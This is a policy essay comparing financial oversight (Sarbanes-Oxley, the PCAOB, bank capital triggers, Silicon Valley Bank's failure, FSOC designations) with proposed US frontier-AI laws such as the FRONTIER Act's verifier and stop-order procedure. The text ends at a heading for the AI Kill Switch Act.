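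Enron, a Texas energy company, had used partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began to examine the company.

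Enron's published reports contained some clues. The investor James Chanos read the reports and began betting against the company in late 2000, a year before it collapsed. Other professionals missed or ignored the clues, and SEC staff had not reviewed Enron's annual report for several years.

The telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, announced in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of everyday costs as long-term investments. This spread the costs over many years and made a loss look like a profit. WorldCom's internal auditors had uncovered the fraud, which Andersen had missed.

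Auditors had answered only to state licensing bodies and a system of self-regulation with little enforcement, according to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014). A part-time oversight board had existed since 1978, but audit firms dominated it and it had little authority.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. As with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, Congress tightened regulation after a disaster.

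A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or omission. They also state that they have evaluated the company's controls and told its auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation is wilful.

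Certification makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove knowledge. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification provision. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. An AI law could similarly require a developer's chief executive to certify that the company had followed its safety framework. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would instead have the company certify its compliance, which puts no particular person at risk.

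Internal controls are procedures that prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The law has required companies to maintain them since 1977. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must report each year on whether the controls work, and the outside auditor must give its own opinion. Congress later exempted companies with a market value below $75 million from the auditor's review. Illinois similarly requires auditors to assess an AI developer's internal controls.

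The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and disciplines those that break the rules. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget and rules. Fees from public companies and brokers fund the board.

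The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Non-audit services fell from about 51 percent of the fees these clients paid their auditors in 2002 to 21 percent in 2005. Independent directors now hire the auditor instead of managers doing so, although the company still pays. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. The PCAOB also considered making companies change audit firms periodically and received 630 comments on the idea, but it never adopted such a rule.

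The consulting ban may have addressed the wrong part of auditors' conflict of interest. Coates and Srinivasan report that researchers have found little evidence that consulting fees made accounts less accurate. An auditor who gives up consulting can still fear losing the audit itself. The auditors that AI developers hire in Illinois could have the same fear.

Almost none of this gave government a say in how companies do business. A company may still borrow recklessly or buy a failing competitor, as long as it reports the results honestly. It may also keep weak internal controls if it discloses them. The act contains a few direct prohibitions, such as a ban on most company loans to executives, but Coates and Srinivasan consider the loan ban relatively ineffective.

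This limited response suited the problem, because Enron and WorldCom had hidden facts that investors needed. A similar law would work well against an AI developer that lied about its tests, but it would do little about one that truthfully reported a dangerous result and released the model anyway.

### The overseer's position in 2026

The PCAOB has survived two attempts to abolish it. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld most of the board's structure but struck down a rule that protected its members from dismissal without good cause. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the board's work to the SEC as part of a budget bill, but the Senate dropped the provision because it did not qualify for the special procedure used for such bills.

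The board is now smaller and less secure. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* describes how SEC chairman Paul Atkins, a longtime critic of the board, set out to fill all five seats with people who would restrain the board's spending. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the board chairman's pay by 52 percent (SEC 2026). Four of the five members are new. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the largest audit firms (SEC 2026).

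Enforcement actions by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) declined in 2025 (Mondaq, *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*). The board has also delayed a new quality control standard for audit firms and is reconsidering its inspections (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026).

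In March the SEC began hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer. But the PCAOB is still active. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement division into five units on 10 November, including the Super Intelligence Unit.

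Atkins argues that the board's fees work like a tax on public companies and that the SEC's supervision is a crucial check on the board's considerable power. That is a fair reason for supervision, but supervision also means that one change of SEC leadership can reshape a body that Congress designed to be independent. A state that licenses AI verifiers could face the same problem, because keeping the licensing body independent of AI companies would not protect it from the politicians who appoint its members.

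A legal requirement to keep investigations secret until they end has also weakened the board. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, says audit firms therefore "slow roll" cases to delay the publicity for years.

### Did compulsory disclosure help investors?

*Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (Stigler, 1964), the first serious attempt to measure the effect of the 1933 act, found little benefit. It compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928 with those from 1949 to 1955, measuring each share's price against the market average to remove the effect of general booms and slumps. In the table, 100 means new common shares kept pace with the market, and 80 means they fell 20 percent behind it.

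| Years after issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares issued 1923–28 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Shares issued 1949–55 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Buyers did badly in both periods. The later shares held up better from the second year on, but only the differences in the third and fourth years were statistically significant. Stigler attributed these differences mainly to the many shares issued in 1928, just before the Great Depression. He had "grave doubts" that the SEC had saved buyers of new shares a single dollar once its costs were counted.

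The later shares also varied much less in performance, with a standard deviation of about 24 points after one year, compared with 44 in the 1920s. Stigler thought the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. In the 1920s, companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 issues in his sample, but only 6 of 26 in the later period. Two critics, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, replied that better information had left investors with fewer surprises and made them warier of risky companies.

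Seligman, a legal scholar who defends mandatory disclosure, adds that Stigler's first results contained many calculation errors. When Friend and Herman corrected them, the later shares did better in all five years, though not always by a significant margin. Even so, the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, because a depression and a world war came between the two periods.

In 1973, George Benston made a better comparison, between companies that had disclosed their sales in their published accounts before the 1934 act and companies that had not. The act changed more for the second group, which made up 38 percent of the companies he studied. He found no significant difference in how the two groups' returns or riskiness changed. But if the new reports contained good news about some companies and bad news about others, the effects on average returns could cancel out.

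Binz and Graham avoided this problem by measuring how strongly share prices reacted to a given change in earnings. They compared Benston's two groups over the three days around each earnings announcement between 1930 and 1938. After the act, reactions grew more among companies that had withheld their sales than among the rest, which suggests that investors found their earnings reports more informative. The increase was larger where SEC enforcement was more intense.

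The effect was also immediate, although many companies took years to start reporting sales. In 1934, 40 percent left them out, and by 1938 that had fallen to 6 percent. Investors may therefore have responded less to the added sales figures than to the prospect of penalties for false reporting. Binz and Graham did not measure the act's costs, so their result doesn't establish that the act was worthwhile overall.

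In 1964 Congress extended the reporting rules to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around when they announced that they had begun to comply. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, these companies outperformed similar exchange-listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent.

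Greenstone and colleagues concluded that disclosure had made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. They could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders. Later researchers questioned whether the law had caused the gain, because most of the companies had already been filing accounts with the dealers' association.

### The costs and benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the 2002 act and concluded that its net effect was still unknown. As with the Toxics Release Inventory, researchers had few unaffected companies for comparison. Stock exchanges also tightened their own rules at about the same time, and the scandals might have made companies more careful even without a new law.

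The evidence is clearest on direct costs. Large companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on complying with section 404 in the first year. For small companies near the $75 million threshold, the auditor's review raised audit fees by about 86 percent, or $528,000 for an average company. Some companies appear to have held down their market value to stay below the threshold, and AI developers could likewise hold down their revenue or computing power if rules set thresholds for them.

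These costs fell as companies gained experience and the PCAOB relaxed its rules in 2007. By 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying about $350,000 a year for the auditor's review. Congress had given the board enough discretion to revise its rules without a new statute. The first AI audit standards will probably need similar revision.

On the benefit side, auditors uncovered 24 percent of detected frauds after the act, up from 6 percent before. About half of the 1,233 small audit firms left the market for public company audits, and those that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. Better controls could explain the drop, but so could less demanding reviews after 2007.

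Disclosing weak controls put pressure on companies but did not force them to change. A company's share price fell by about 1 percent on average when it disclosed a serious weakness. Of 733 companies that disclosed one, 59 percent fixed it within a year, but 30 percent still had it after three years.

Only about a third of the companies that later had to make major corrections to their accounts had reported a weakness in their financial controls beforehand. Those that had were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC sanctions after the correction, probably because their managers could not claim to have been unaware of the problem. An AI developer that reports a flaw in its safeguards could face the same risk if the flaw later leads to an accident, which strengthens the case for leniency towards developers that report promptly.

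The 2008 financial crisis again tested auditing under the act, with mixed results. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. One large study found that auditors showed no ability to identify the riskiest banks, although short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, did identify them. Other studies found that banks with more independent or more specialised auditing did somewhat better.

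### Where the comparison with AI fails

Securities disclosure mainly protects people who can act on it. An investor who reads that a company is in trouble can refuse to buy its shares or offer a lower price, and one who buys anyway has accepted the risk. Someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model's help may never have used the model, and reading its system card would not have let them opt out of the danger.

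Investors also have a financial reason to read disclosures closely. Chanos studied Enron's accounts because he could profit from finding something wrong. Researchers and journalists read AI companies' safety frameworks, but few of them profit from finding a flaw. Customers may care more about what a model can do for them than about its risks to other people.

Financial fraud hurts outsiders too. Many of Enron's employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. But money can at least partly make up for a financial loss. WorldCom's investors, for example, recovered about $6 billion in settlements. No settlement would make up for mass deaths caused by an AI system, and the damages could exceed everything its developer owned.

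Financial auditors can also rely on accounting rules that the profession has developed since the 1930s. The independent verifiers described in several AI bills would have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model was safe enough.

Congress requires more than disclosure from banks, whose failures can also hurt people who never invested in them. A listed bank must publish audited accounts like any other public company, and it must also meet capital rules, which limit how much of its business it can fund with borrowed money.

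## US banking law: enforcement tied to capital ratios

US banking law ties enforcement to capital levels through a system called prompt corrective action, which dates from 1991. Restrictions on a bank tighten as its capital falls below successive set levels, and at the lowest level its regulator must normally close it within 90 days. The system performed badly in the financial crisis after 2007, and the losses at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 did not trigger it.

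### Why Congress limited regulators' discretion

In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions, which mainly made home loans, stay open in the hope that they would recover. The owners had little left to lose, so some gambled with government-insured deposits, and the eventual losses grew.

Bank supervisors were also reluctant to impose sanctions. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts did not raise the bank's capital or correct the underlying problem. The regulators could choose from a wide range of sanctions but preferred to work with banks informally, which kept them near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

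Congress passed the new system that December. The statute, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* of the U.S. Code, directs regulators to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses this fund to repay depositors when a bank fails, generally up to $250,000 each. If regulators close a bank while its assets are still worth more than its debts, the fund should lose little or nothing.

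### The five categories

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other creditors. A bank with $1,000 million in assets and $940 million in debts has $60 million in capital, so it can lose $60 million before it becomes insolvent. Its capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets, is 6 percent.

Regulators use several versions of this ratio. The leverage ratio divides "tier 1" capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by average total assets. The risk-based ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Each risk-based ratio uses a different measure of capital. Common equity tier 1 is the narrowest, while total capital also includes some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans.

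The current limits come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, part of the official online collection of federal regulations:

| Category | Total risk-based | Tier 1 risk-based | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
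| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet all four limits to count as well or adequately capitalized. Some small banks can use a simpler test to qualify as well capitalized, and the largest banks must meet an additional leverage limit.

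The statute attaches these consequences to the categories:

- A well capitalized bank faces no special restrictions. But no bank, whatever its category, may pay a dividend if doing so would leave it undercapitalized.
- An adequately capitalized bank faces limits on brokered deposits, which it attracts through middlemen.
- An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and any parent company must guarantee that the bank will follow it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets. It also generally may not buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.
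- For a significantly undercapitalized bank, the regulator must take at least one further measure, such as making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or replace its managers. The bank needs permission to pay its senior executives bonuses or raise their pay. The same rules apply to an undercapitalized bank that does not produce an acceptable plan or carry it out.
- A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's permission for major transactions outside its usual business, and after 60 days it must generally stop payments on its subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind its other debts). Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver to wind up the bank or a conservator to run it.

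The regulator can avoid the last step only if the FDIC agrees that another course would serve the statute's purpose better, and it must record why. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. After about nine months, a bank that is still critically undercapitalized can stay open only if it is solvent and improving, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they don't expect it to fail.

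Regulators also have some discretion to act earlier. After notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were one category lower, unless that would put it in the lowest category. They can also use their ordinary powers, such as ordering a bank to stop a dangerous practice, at any capital level.

If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate why the bank failed and how the regulator supervised it. None of the three state AI laws requires a similar review of the regulator after a serious incident.

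### One bank's fall through the categories

Suppose the bank with $60 million in capital starts losing money on property loans. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all its capital is common equity and its risk-weighted assets are always half its total assets. Its three risk-based ratios are then identical, and each is twice its leverage ratio.

| Report | Capital | Total assets | Leverage ratio | Risk-based ratios | Category | What now applies |
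|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $60m | $1,000m | 6.0% | 12.0% | Well capitalized | No special restrictions |
| 30 June | $45m | $985m | 4.6% | 9.1% | Adequately capitalized | Limits on brokered deposits |
| 30 September | $35m | $975m | 3.6% | 7.2% | Undercapitalized | Capital plan; no dividends; no growth without an accepted plan |
| 31 December | $25m | $965m | 2.6% | 5.2% | Significantly undercapitalized | At least one further measure; limits on executive pay |
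| 31 March | $15m | $955m | 1.6% | 3.1% | Critically undercapitalized | Receiver or conservator within 90 days |

In June the bank could still pay a $5 million dividend, but the law would forbid a $6 million one because it would push the bank's leverage ratio below 4 percent. In September the bank could return to the adequate category by raising a little over $4 million from investors. By December it would need about $14 million, and investors would have more reason to fear losing their money in a closure.

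The bank's plan would be due in mid-November, and the regulator would normally have 60 days to respond, until mid-January. By then the bank would already be in the next category. If it didn't recover after the final report, it would normally close by the end of June, a year after it first left the top category.

### How the system performed after 2007

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the system's first severe test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the undercapitalized category or lower between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without ever being classed as undercapitalized.

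All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. When GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, prompt corrective action appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A bank that closed with capital near 2 percent should have had enough assets to cover its debts if its accounts were right. Losses of more than a quarter of assets mean the assets were worth far less than the accounts showed, although some of the loss came from selling them in a slump.

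Capital is a lagging indicator. When borrowers fall behind on payments, a bank may not recognise the full loss for months, and its capital falls only when it does. In mid-2007, bad loans made up 1.6 percent of assets at the banks that would later fail, against 0.7 percent at healthy ones. By early 2008 the figures were 4.5 and 1.3 percent, yet most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Some banks also lost capital too fast for the enforcement steps to work in order. Of the 270 that failed after entering the process, 39 entered it as critically undercapitalized.

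GAO tested a statistical model that combined capital with other warning signs, such as bad loans, low earnings and a shortage of assets that a bank could sell quickly. Using data from early 2008, the model gave the banks that later bypassed the process an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. If that estimate was right, about four in five banks with such a score would survive the year, so imposing severe restrictions on all of them would burden many banks that were not about to fail. The score is a useful warning, but it is better suited to deciding which banks to inspect than which to close.

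Regulators usually had warning. Of 252 failed banks, more than 80 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 percent faced no enforcement action under powers other than the automatic capital trigger until the last 90 days before failure. Regulators had the discretion to act early but often did not use it, and the automatic trigger came too late to compensate.

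The regulators still valued the system. It helped state officials close banks despite pressure to wait, and the 90-day period gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Banks also held extra capital to stay clear of the limits. A comparison of failed banks can't measure that last benefit, because it leaves out any bank that the extra capital saved. An industry group objected that the rules made downturns worse by forcing banks to preserve capital just when they needed to use it.

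GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on signs of trouble other than capital ratios. In 2013 regulators raised the capital limits instead, and GAO found that they had not added any other kind of trigger by June 2015. Higher limits trigger enforcement sooner as a bank's capital ratio falls, but they don't help with losses that the ratio leaves out.

### Silicon Valley Bank

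Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, was one of the fastest-growing large banks in the United States. Its assets rose from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's legally required report on the failure, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the market value of those bonds fell sharply.

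SVB's capital ratios did not reflect most of this loss, for two reasons. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it is repaid can classify it as "held to maturity" and leave changes in its market price out of its capital. A bank records bonds it might sell earlier at market value, but SVB had opted to exclude the resulting gains and losses from its regulatory capital.

At the end of 2022, the common equity tier 1 ratio of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was 12.1 percent. The Federal Reserve calculated that counting losses on available-for-sale bonds would have lowered it only to 10.4 percent, still far above the 6.5 percent minimum for a well-capitalized bank. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) put the much larger losses on held-to-maturity bonds at more than $15 billion, against tangible common equity of $11.8 billion. Even after allowing for tax, counting those losses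 too would have left almost no capital.

In 2023, regulators proposed making all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealized losses on bonds available for sale when calculating their capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023). That change alone would not have moved Silicon Valley Bank out of the top capital category.

A government bond pays its full value at maturity, so a trigger that followed every change in its price could impose restrictions on sound banks. The held-to-maturity rule avoids this, but it works only if the bank can keep its bonds until they mature. About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, which would force the bank to sell bonds at a loss.

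On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They asked for a further $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's banking regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated the cost to its fund at $16.1 billion. SVB had gone from well capitalized to closed without passing through the categories in between. Prompt corrective action relies on quarterly reports and gives banks 45 days to write a plan, so it would have been far too slow for this run. A better ratio could have helped only by forcing action months earlier.

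SVB's supervisors could also have acted without the trigger. The bank's quarterly reports included the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds, as Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee. The Federal Reserve's monitoring staff had identified SVB as having some of the largest unrealised losses on such bonds, and its parent was on a watch list by June 2022. But the Federal Reserve OIG found that the examiners had focused on the bank's management processes and paid too little attention to its finances. In November 2022 they discussed lowering its rating for market risk, but planned to tell the bank only in early 2023. They scheduled a review of its interest rate risk for May. When SVB failed, its official ratings for market risk and liquidity were still satisfactory.

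The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in a review that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Fed had the evidence in its files, as the regulator did in the General Motors ignition switch case.

In August 2026 two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, told their examiners to focus more narrowly on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That focus might have helped at SVB, but it could also delay action at banks where poor management is the first sign of trouble.

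### The council's power to designate, and MetLife

For large financial companies that are not banks, such as insurers, Congress chose a discretionary trigger. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company could threaten US financial stability, as ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) explains. No ratio triggers this decision, which is called designation. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must agree to it, and the council must reconsider each designation every year.

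In 2013 and 2014 the council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife, a large life insurer, sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled its designation in March 2016.

Collyer found that the council had departed from its 2012 guidance without saying so. In that guidance, the council said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and considered only what would follow. She also held that the council had not properly supported its predictions of how losses would spread to other firms. She faulted it for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency had to consider costs when deciding whether a regulation was "appropriate".

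This ruling is hard to dispute in requiring an agency to explain why it is departing from its own published policy. Its demand for better predictions is more troublesome, because the council's job is to prevent rare disasters, for which there is little data. Few analysts in 2006 would have thought AIG likely to need a government rescue. The EPA had faced a similar problem when it tried to ban asbestos, although it had far more evidence of harm.

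The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court decided these questions. By the end of that year, none of the four companies was still designated. GE Capital had earned its release in 2016 by selling most of its business and becoming much less of a risk, which is how the discretionary power was meant to work.

### What each kind of trigger gains and loses

A bank knows in advance which ratio will bring which restriction, and its regulator doesn't have to prove that the bank threatens the financial system. A fixed limit also makes it harder for a company to talk officials out of acting. But a numerical trigger covers only what the number measures. Companies can also arrange their affairs to improve the number, and legislators or regulators can weaken the trigger by changing how companies calculate it.

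A discretionary trigger lets officials consider any kind of evidence and act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But officials can wait too long, and a company can challenge their reasoning in court. A new administration may also change the policy before officials have used it.

Capital ratios rest on long-established accounting rules, but they missed SVB's losses because those rules let the bank leave out losses on its bonds. An automatic trigger for AI would have to use less settled measures. A limit based on dangerous-capability tests would track danger better than one based on training compute, but if the law required tests only before public release, the limit could similarly miss a model used only internally.

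### The council's current policy

The council has changed its approach to designation with each recent administration. Its 2019 guidance made designation a last resort, and its 2023 guidance made it easier. On 25 March 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

Under the proposal, the council would first try to address risky activities across the market and designate a company only if that did not work. It would also have to assess how likely the company was to get into serious difficulty and find that the benefits of designation justified the costs. The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) also describes a new "off-ramp." Before designating a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to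 reduce the threat, and give them time to do so.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would direct attention to risky practices instead of singling out individual firms. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm analysis, concludes that it would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The 2023 guidance stays in force until the council adopts a final replacement (FSOC, 2026). At its 29 September meeting, the council judged the financial system resilient and announced no designations (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

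The proposal would turn much of Collyer's ruling into the council's own policy. A designation that followed all these steps would be easier to defend in court but would take longer to make. The off-ramp suits a company like GE Capital, which had years to sell businesses, but it would help little in a run that emptied a quarter of a company's accounts in a day.

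## Proposed US laws that contain both stages

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would require AI developers to report to the federal government and let a cabinet secretary order them to stop a model. No US law on frontier AI yet combines reporting requirements with that power. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the clearest American example of a proposal designed to move from disclosure to enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) focuses on the power to shut models down. Neither bill has passed the House, and Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act.

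### Three tiers of developer

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the state laws do and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It then adds duties as a company grows. The higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending, both measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
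|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; summarise risks from internal use; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

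The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. On its own, it would cover a well-funded start-up whose sales are too low for SB 53's heavier duties. But a developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. So if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model itself.

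Most of the disclosure duties follow Illinois's law, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The bill is stricter in two respects. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the states leave largely to each company. Developers would also have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if someone is killed or injured.

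The fine for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A developer that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and sue to collect the fines.

### What a licensed verifier would judge

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A verifier for a very large developer has the harder job of judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally.

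The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. The bill requires verifiers to consider the probability and size of both benefits and harms, though it does not prescribe this calculation. The EPA struggled to make a similar comparison for asbestos, even with decades of medical research, and verifiers would have far less evidence. The people who bear the risk also may not be those who benefit.

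A verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If a verifier concludes between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must notify both the government and the developer within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time.

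To get a licence, a verifier must submit its methods for approval and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended changes. This gives verifiers a reason to be candid, although the developer still chooses and pays them, just as companies choose and pay their financial auditors. The risk of losing the licence matters more because victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone.

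### From a referral to an order

The enforcement stage could begin with a verifier's warning, after which the steps are:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents such a risk, he or she can issue a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
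3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that sets out the facts and reasons.
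6. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding.

The Secretary can also start at the second step without a referral, so smaller developers, which have no licensed verifier, can still receive an order.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing and would receive a decision by 10 April. The order would lapse on 15 April unless a final order had replaced it. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July.

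The Secretary could stop a model's training, release or internal use, in whole or in part. An order might bar one group of users, or allow use only with certain safeguards. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It could not recall weights that a developer had already published, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them.

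Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted. The bill also forbids a second provisional order on substantially the same facts, much as the Supreme Court stopped the SEC from repeatedly renewing its trading suspensions. Final orders have no such limit, so a continuing danger could justify repeated renewals.

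### Burden of proof and the courts

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill does not define "adequate". It also lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would be the first to judge it. Developers would still have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it was given no hearing and less than 90 minutes to comply with the export-control directive.

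A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This standard is generally easier for the government to meet than the "substantial evidence" test that applied to the EPA's asbestos ban.

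Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. A provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the June directive, which lasted 18 days.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use other laws for other reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the risk of foreign military use as his reason in June, and a future secretary could try to avoid the procedure by citing the same risk.

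### The AI Kill Switch Act

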